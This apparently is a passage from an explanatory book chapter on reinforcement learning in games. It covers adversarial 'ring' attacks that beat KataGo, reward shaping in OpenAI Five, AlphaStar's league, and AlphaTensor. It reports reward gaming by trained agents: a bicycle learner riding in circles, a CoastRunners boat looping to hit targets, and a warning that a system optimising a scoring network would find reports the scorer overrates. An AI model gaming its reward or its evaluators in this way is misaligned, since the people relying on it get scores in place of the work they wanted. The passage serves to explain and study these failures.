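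A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to win by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules, and the researchers had switched off its human-style options. Both facts are evidence against some people's suspicion that KataGo was merely following human etiquette by passing in a position that looked won.

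The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and the new attacker found a different weakness.

### The ring

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point directly next to it. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

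In a simple example, 16 black stones form a rectangular ring seven points wide and three high. The ring encloses a row of five points, with white stones on four of them and an empty point at one end. Outside, safe white stones fill every point next to the ring. The empty point is therefore the last liberty of both the black ring and the four white stones inside it. If Black plays there first, Black captures the four stones and has enough room to stay alive, but if White does, White captures all 16 black stones.

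A beginner can work this out by counting, but KataGo often gets such positions wrong. Wu suspects that its network passes information from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when it has come back to the start, and so counts the same liberty several times. After three laps of the small ring, one liberty would count as three, and Black would seem to have time to play elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game so that the ring no longer closed. The best moves stayed the same and the score changed by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the new position very differently. So the closed ring seems to cause the error, though the test doesn't show that double counting is the mechanism.

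In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the attacker began building a small square of stones that looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually surrounded it. From move 74, the attacker surrounded those stones in turn, taking more than a hundred moves to do so. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move at any time until move 189. In games like this, its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

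### More search helps, up to a point

KataGo's strength depends on how many visits its search makes, where a visit is one simulation of the kind AlphaZero runs. The researchers estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
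| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so the last row is far beyond normal use. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with a million visits and reran them with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Attackers trained against deeper search had learned to set traps that take more moves to play out. On average, the capture came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games against shallower search.

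The attacker itself plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt this made much difference.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would expect to beat anyone.

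Without further training, the attacking network also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This is modest transfer of a trained model, in a narrow sense. Strong human players almost never beat those programs, but several people have now done so using rings.

### Average and worst-case performance

A program can be excellent on average and very bad at its worst. If p(o) is the share of games it plays against opponent o, and w(o) is its chance of beating that opponent, then

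average performance = sum of p(o) · w(o) over all opponents

worst-case performance = the smallest w(o)

Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and meets the ring attacker in one game out of a thousand. With 4,096 visits, it beats the attacker 2.7% of the time. Its average win rate is 0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.027, or about 99.8%, while its worst-case win rate is 2.7%. A rating based on ordinary games would barely reflect this weakness.

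*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard based on what people can do. A program fails if an all-knowing observer could find decisions that a person of ordinary skill, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally handle much better than the program does. The standard doesn't require perfect play, but KataGo still fails it because an amateur would defend the ring correctly virtually every time.

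### Three attempts at a repair

Wu first changed KataGo's training games. From December 2022, he started about 0.08% of them from ring positions he had selected and edited by hand, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again with rings.

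Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In each of the first defence's nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained it from scratch. Wu had proposed that convolution might cause the weakness, because it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

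| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's search (visits) | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
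| | The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no good reason, then tries to capture one in return. The rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. One input to KataGo's network marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network received the relevant information.

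Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After Wu added positions from the two December 2023 attackers to the training data, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then needed 293 days of GPU time to retrain an older attacker until it won again. Its rings were larger and more oblong, which hardly matters to a human defender.

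The arms race's computation figures are more encouraging than its win rates. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a large enough collection of attacks could plausibly protect a program, if someone could find them with little computation. But the hardened program became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

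The transformer result largely rules out convolution as the cause of the vulnerability. Even the original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The attacker behind the 78% in the table used more than four times as much computation in its full training as the transformer did, so that figure doesn't show that such attacks take little computation.

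The 56% result comes from a network released in May 2024 and may not describe the current program. KataGo has continued to train since then, and its developers were still asking people to donate computing time in the May 2026 release notes.

KataGo lost a well-known series in July 2026 for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, lost the first game and won the next two, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and then protected his lead. This was ordinary strong play, so the series is evidence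 about the size of KataGo's advantage over the best humans, not about how it handles rings.

### What self-play leaves out

Under idealised conditions, some forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this guarantee does not extend to real training. KataGo learns from positions in games against itself, and two copies that play alike rarely build a large ring of stones and surround it. The network therefore sees few such rings in training. It loses few games by misjudging them, so training does not correct its errors.

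Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, partly because they had ruled out convolution, but they leave open that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. The failed repairs suggest that lack of practice is only part of the problem. KataGo learned to handle the rings it practised on, but not slightly different ones. A person who knows how to count liberties can do so for a group of any shape. In Chollet's terms, the network's generalisation was local even within Go.

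The repairs also required human work in a process that was supposed to need less of it. Someone had to discover the weakness, and Wu then spent hours preparing examples. Besides the ladder feature, he had earlier added a large collection of variations from an opening that programs misplayed. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did in StarCraft, may find more of these gaps automatically, but it takes more computation.

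### How much rare failures matter

These losses arguably matter less than they seem to. Humans have blind spots too, but nobody has tested them the way KataGo was tested. The ring attacker trained on about a million games, many of them against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. A professional who lost one large ring would watch for the next, so part of KataGo's disadvantage comes from the decision to keep it fixed.

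The failures are also rare when nobody is looking for them. Wu published KataGo in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses in that time. For reviewing an ordinary game, average performance matters most, and KataGo's is excellent.

The first argument is a fair warning against comparing a frozen program with a person who can adapt. But the program's mistakes are still of a different kind, since an amateur avoids these traps without ever having seen them. The second argument holds only if nobody searches for such attacks, and a search has to succeed only once. Finding the ring attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but Pelrine needed only the game records to repeat it.

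In open-ended tasks, the training process may itself search for a scoring network's weaknesses. A network that scores market reports might agree with human judges on nearly all ordinary reports, but a system trained to get higher scores from that network would tend to find the reports the network overrates, much as the attacker in Go found rings.

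## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: hand-set rewards and staged training

Go players see the whole board, take turns and finish within a few hundred moves. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a program to play Dota 2 and DeepMind trained one to play StarCraft II, video games in which none of this is true. OpenAI's program beat the world champions, and DeepMind's reached the top league. To achieve these results, both companies used a good deal of the kind of human knowledge that the later board-game programs did without.

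In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, which earns gold and experience, buys equipment and grows stronger during the game. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a large building in the enemy base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units, so they have to guess what the other side is doing elsewhere.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI Five learned to play. The program acts about seven times a second, or roughly 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. At a typical step it has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of one neural network control the five heroes, and each picks its actions directly from what it has observed so far, without tree search.

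OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an existing algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the network predicted, and keeps each update small. OpenAI's main contribution was to run PPO on a very large scale. The program played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three private games against the professional team Team Secret, and then both its games at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. It won all twelve of its later games against leading teams, including two in April 2019 against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play it online for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

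### The parts of Dota 2 that people handled

OpenAI first made the game smaller. Dota 2 players could choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported 17. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once.

Hand-written rules determined which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought, which it kept ready for use, and how a courier carried them from the shop. A separate program chose the heroes before each match. OpenAI trained a small extra network to predict the winner, computed its prediction for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups, and used a minimax search to pick the best hero available at each turn.

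Most of the scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gave it control of more actions over time. This was risky because a network that uses a new action badly at first may learn never to take it, and so miss the rare occasions when it helps.

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each step, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of an image of the screen. The developers tried to include only information a person could find, but the program got all of it at once, while a person has to click on things to see some of it. Drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing power the project needed.

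The developers also varied the training games. Heroes started with random amounts of gold, experience, armour and speed, in random line-ups. Early in training, the heroes always lost to Roshan, a powerful monster that waits at a fixed place on the map, so the policy learned to stay away, even once the heroes were strong enough to win. OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that in some games it was easy to kill and the policy could learn that killing it was worthwhile.

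Another variation was probably unnecessary. All five heroes had learned to move together along one of the three main paths, or lanes, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources elsewhere. The developers began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. They later tested training without this rule and found little difference.

In OpenAI's Dota 2 system, scripts bought a fixed list of items during matches. In training, OpenAI altered the list at random, using statistics on what people usually buy for each hero. According to Berner and colleagues, these statistics were the only data from human games that the system used.

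### A price list for Dota 2

A reward for winning alone would arrive once in 20,000 steps. OpenAI added rewards for things that players generally agree are good, and these are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 points of experience | 0.2 | The hero |
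| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the penalty for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward.

The program then subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the final minutes would otherwise have dominated the learning. A barracks that fell after 30 minutes was therefore worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3, while a win was always worth 5.

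The third adjustment, which OpenAI calls team spirit, sets how far heroes share their rewards. If ρ is what a hero earned itself and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ) · ρ + τ · ρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the goal of the game, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes early learning harder because a hero's reward depends mostly on what others did. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 as training went on.

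Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the usual way of designing such rewards as ad hoc trial and error. OpenAI needed less of this for Dota 2. People who knew the game set the rewards at the start and changed them only slightly afterwards.

The program could learn without the hand-set rewards, though far more slowly. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded it only for the final win or loss, and it reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about four games in five. Nobody tested whether the program could have reached the champions' level from wins and losses alone.

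### A bonus that can be collected forever

Extra rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard example, from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward over and over.

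A smaller example shows what went wrong. A program starts on square A and can step to square B. From B it can step back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. A reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, so the discount factor, γ, is 0.99. To guide the program, someone adds a bonus of 1 each time it reaches B.

Going straight to the goal now earns 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever earns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, which adds up to 50.25, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

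Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is. A step from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let the potential be 1 at B and 0 at A and at the goal. Stepping from A to B earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back to A earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 after one step's delay, so the round trip earns 0 in total. Stepping from B to the goal also earns −1, which cancels the bonus for reaching B in the same way.

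| Plan | Goal reward only | +1 for every arrival at B | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.90 | 10.90 | 9.90 |
| Return to A once, then go to the goal | 9.70 | 11.68 | 9.70 |
| Step between A and B forever | 0 | 50.25 | 0 |

The general proof is short. Add up the discounted bonuses over a game that starts at s₀ and ends after n steps at sₙ. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. What remains is

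γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the potential is zero wherever a game can end, and it approaches zero in a game that goes on forever. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the program does. This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, even if the designer's potentials are completely wrong.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses the condition about endings and adds that the guarantee still holds if the designer keeps revising the potentials during training. Giving each bonus only once per game would also have stopped the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which route is best.

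A bonus that cannot change the best policy can still help a program find it. The program in the example earns 0.99 for its first step to B, before it has ever seen the goal. For a learner that keeps a table of values, like the tic-tac-toe program, the bonus has the same effect as filling in the table with the potentials before training, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows. How much this helps depends on how good the potentials are. When *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of bonus on a humanoid robot, the robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses, but engineers could set the size of those bonuses with much less care.

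OpenAI Five's rewards resemble this scheme only loosely, and Berner and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover these rewards. The health reward comes close, because losing health cancels the reward earned by recovering it. The gold reward does not, because a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for it and can earn that reward again.

The developers found direct evidence that maximizing the shaped reward and winning were different goals. While looking for the cause of a failed software change, one of them set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the program began to win about 55% of its games against its unaltered self. They believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

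### The boat that never finished

OpenAI had already seen a much worse mismatch in CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course but score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to raise this score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average.

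The theorem about potentials could not have prevented this, because it guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best. Here the original reward was the game's own score, and circling scored higher than racing. OpenAI had assumed that a high score meant a good race, a mistake that was obvious after watching the boat for a minute.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race. DeepMind took that approach with StarCraft II.

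### Surgery on a trained network

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, its developers added heroes, items and inputs, and Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions of the game. A network normally has to restart training from scratch when its inputs change. To avoid this, OpenAI developed techniques it called "surgery" for carrying a trained network over to the changed program, and used them more than twenty times.

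The simplest operation adds an input. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x + 3y, and the developers want to supply a third number, z, such as the time until new monsters appear. They change the formula to 2x + 3y + 0z. The network plays exactly as before, and further training changes the zero if z is useful.

New actions were harder to add. When OpenAI gave the network control of buying dead heroes back into the game, it used the option badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games full of bad decisions. The developers got better results by introducing the change in a few training games and slowly raising the share to 100%. A new version of Dota 2 came out shortly before the match with OG, and the developers switched to it eight days beforehand.

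Surgery is an example of transferring a trained model, because the network kept its skill when the game changed. But the old and new tasks were nearly identical, and people had to engineer each transfer.

To find out what surgery had cost, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of everything.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
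| Computation for updating the network, in petaflop/s-days | 770 by the match with OG | 150 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion per second. The figures exclude the machines that ran the games and chose the actions, which cost about twice as much as the ones that updated the network.

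Rerun needed a fifth of the original run's computation and became much stronger, so the patched network had evidently not reached the strength the design allowed. But Rerun depended on the first ten months, when the developers worked out the final inputs, rewards and settings it used. By this comparison, working those out took roughly four times as much computation as the learning itself.

Even Rerun needed some help, because with all items available from the start, it got worse once it began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. OpenAI Five had encountered this item only after months of training. The developers had added things to the game in an order chosen mostly for convenience, but that order had also served as a curriculum.

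### AlphaStar and a million human games

In the usual form of StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races with different units. There are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

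AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It had no list of hand-set rewards for events during the game, but it faced a problem that self-play alone does not solve well. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will play worse at first because it does not know how to use them. It would need thousands of correct actions in a row to discover that aircraft are worth building. MuZero faced a similar difficulty in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

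DeepMind used human games to get past this, in three ways:

1. AlphaStar first learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games, from the top 22% of players. This imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players.
2. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network.
3. In some games it also earned a reward for following a plan from a human game, such as the first 20 things a player had built.

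People also had to design the opponents. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest self may cycle through them without getting better. DeepMind trained a league of twelve networks and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. It had created almost 900 copies by the end of training.

The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones meant to win. They played half their games against past members of the league, choosing each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a higher p favours difficult opponents more strongly. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

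Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, much as the ring attacker did with KataGo, but here the main agents could learn from losing. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind reset the exploiters to the network trained by imitation from time to time so that they would find new weaknesses.

DeepMind also measured what each part contributed, using shorter training runs on one map with one race. It rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

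| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| … with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| … and rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |
| … and main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
| … and league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the program scored lower than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. More training might have narrowed the gap, and AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can sometimes succeed without human games. But with this amount of training, human data mattered far more than the league. Keeping the program close to human play throughout training helped more than simply starting from imitation, which added little to what imitation alone had achieved.

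The league's main benefit was reliability. In the same tests, a program trained by self-play alone was rated 1,519, and one that also played past opponents was rated only slightly higher, at 1,540. But the self-play program kept forgetting how to beat strategies it had once mastered, and its win rate against whichever earlier version was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other program.

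### Human speed and human maps

A computer can win at StarCraft just by being fast, and earlier bots used tens of thousands of actions a minute. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do. It also reacted with a delay, partly because it decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. A professional player approved these conditions, though AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can.

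Surprisingly, halving the permitted number of actions barely changed the program's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. With the higher limit, the program may have spent its training on perfecting fast manoeuvres instead of learning different strategies. The camera made play harder, and the imitating network beat the game's strongest standard bot 87% of the time with it and 96% without it.

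DeepMind gave AlphaStar 44 days of league training, then entered it anonymously on StarCraft II's official server. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. These matches do not show whether someone could have learned to exploit it, because its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not study it over many games.

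A few weeks before the test, the game's publisher had changed the set of maps in use. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set. Human players regularly have to adapt to new maps. Limiting the maps was reasonable for a test of playing strength, but the test therefore did not show how much of AlphaStar's skill would carry over even to another map of the same game.

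Vinyals and colleagues present AlphaStar as the less restricted of the two programs, since it played the full game through a camera and chose what to build. OpenAI Five played with a reduced set of heroes and used scripts to buy items. But people helped both programs find a sensible long-term plan. OpenAI wrote the item scripts by hand, and DeepMind took building plans from human games. OpenAI Five's policy learned the rest without imitating human players.

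### A robot hand trained on imperfect simulations

OpenAI also used Rapid, the training system behind OpenAI Five, to train a five-fingered robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to a requested position without dropping it. It practised only in simulation, where it gained about a hundred years of experience in roughly two days of training with PPO.

No simulator gets friction and touch exactly right, as Chelsea Finn had found with bottle caps. A policy trained in only one simulated world may depend on the simulator's errors and then fail on a real hand. OpenAI therefore used domain randomisation, which means training across many simulated worlds that differ at random. The developers varied the block's size and weight, the friction of the fingers, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command took effect. Nobody knew the true values, but if they lay within the range, the real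 hand would be one more variation. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to a particular world by observing how the block responded.

In OpenAI's 2018 tests, the real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row after training with these variations and zero after training without them. Berner and colleagues compare the method to their random changes to Dota 2, which were meant to prepare the program for unfamiliar human strategies.

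The learning algorithm and the training system carried over from Dota 2. People had to rebuild nearly everything else:

- a physics simulation of the hand and the block, with a range for every quantity they varied
- inputs that described the fingertips and the block, and a second network to locate the block from camera images
- actions that moved finger joints
- a reward for reducing the angle between the block's position and the requested one, with 5 extra for success and a penalty of 20 for dropping it

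The reward for reducing the angle works almost like a potential, since turning the block away and back again earns nothing overall.

OpenAI trained the hand's network from scratch, so this is method transfer. In 2019 the company extended the project to a Rubik's cube, using a procedure that automatically widened the range of variations as the hand improved. An ordinary solving program chose which faces to turn, and the network only had to turn them. On the hardest scrambles, the hand succeeded about one time in five.

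### Better learning or broader intelligence

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that they show progress in reinforcement learning but none in general intelligence. On this view, the programs came from giving an old method vastly more practice in worlds that people had carefully prepared. Each network could play only one game, and neither company reported testing its network on another.

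The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the games themselves. OpenAI Five could not have relied on memorisation in thousands of matches against strangers, and it usually adapted easily to a new version of Dota 2. It could also learn from distant consequences, and it played better when its developers made it give more weight to rewards 6 to 12 minutes away. In Chollet's terms, this is good generalisation within a known task, and it was far from obvious beforehand that PPO could achieve it in a game of 20,000 steps.

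None of this tests what a network can do on a task its developers did not prepare it for, so the sceptic's reading fits the evidence better. Still, the progress extended beyond games. The same algorithm learned to play Dota 2 and to turn a real block, two tasks with very little in common.

The two teams differed on how widely their methods would apply. Berner and colleagues suggest that their method could solve any continuous two-team game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run at once. The robot hand shows that the method does not need an opposing team, but it too depended on a simulator. DeepMind (2019) expected its methods to apply to "many other domains", and Vinyals and colleagues mention personal assistants and self-driving cars. Like those tasks, StarCraft involves hidden information and a huge choice of actions,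 but it also has a perfect simulator and an exact score, which they lack.

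## Engineering problems rewritten as games: matrix multiplication, fusion plasma and chips

Engineering problems often come without a simulator or a score, so people who wanted to use game-playing methods on them had to build both. Their success depended largely on how closely the game matched the real problem.

### Matrix multiplication as a one-player game

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, above all when they run neural networks. If the entries of two 2×2 matrices, read row by row, are a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, the entries of their product are

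c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of extra additions. The saving grows with size, because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

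*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for a program called AlphaTensor. The board is a tensor, which for 2×2 matrices is a 4×4×4 block of numbers. The entry at (i, j, k) is 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ, and 0 otherwise. For example, a₂b₃ is a term in c₁, so the entry at (2, 3, 1) is 1. The board starts with eight 1s, one for each product in the formulas above.

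To make a move, the player writes down three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢ·vⱼ·wₖ from every entry of the board. A block built from three lists in this way is called a rank-one term. Each move stands for one multiplication,

m = (u₁a₁ + … + u₄a₄) · (v₁b₁ + … + v₄b₄)

and w gives the number of times m counts towards each of c₁ to c₄. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the game ends when the whole board is 0. The moves then add up exactly to the starting board, which proves that the multiplications give the right answer for any two matrices. The best possible score therefore corresponds to the fewest multiplications.

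The schoolbook method clears one entry per move and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7:

| Move | Multiplication | Added to | Subtracted from | Non-zero entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 8 |
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | c₃ | c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | | 12 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | c₂ | c₁ | 8 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | | 4 |
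| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | | 0 |

As a check, c₂ receives moves 3 and 5, and a₁(b₂ − b₄) + (a₁ + a₂)b₄ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

The last column suggests why the game is hard. Strassen's first move clears two of the 1s but creates six entries of −1, and after five moves the board is as full as it was at the start. A player who always cleared as many entries as possible would never begin this way. Looking ahead helps, and AlphaTensor does this with AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search.

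DeepMind had to adapt the search because the games have too many moves to list. If each number in a move can be any whole number from −2 to 2, even the 2×2 game has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible moves, and most of the interesting games have more than 10¹². The network therefore proposes a sample of moves, and the search considers only those. AlphaTensor also values a position by how well its best continuations might turn out, instead of by the average, because one good game is enough to find a method that can be reused indefinitely.

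People supplied a good deal besides the game itself:

- They chose the range of numbers allowed in a move, which could exclude some good methods.
- They set a limit on the length of a game, with a penalty for whatever was left on the board.
- They designed the network to suit tensors.
- They generated 5 million practice problems with known solutions. Taking a tensor apart is hard, but anyone can make a solved problem by choosing random moves and adding them up.
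- They rewrote each starting board in about 100,000 equivalent forms. A solution to any of them converts back into a solution to the original.

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. This works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly to 4,096×4,096 matrices, it uses about 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. By combining its discoveries, the researchers improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

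DeepMind also changed the reward to include the measured running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on that chip, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. Methods tuned for a graphics processor did less well on Google's TPU, and vice versa.

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but a single AlphaTensor network learned all the matrix sizes up to 5×5. Fawzi and colleagues report that it did better than networks trained on a single size, so training on one size helped with others. This is a modest kind of trained-model transfer, because the network was trained on every size it was tested on.

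### Random changes without a neural network

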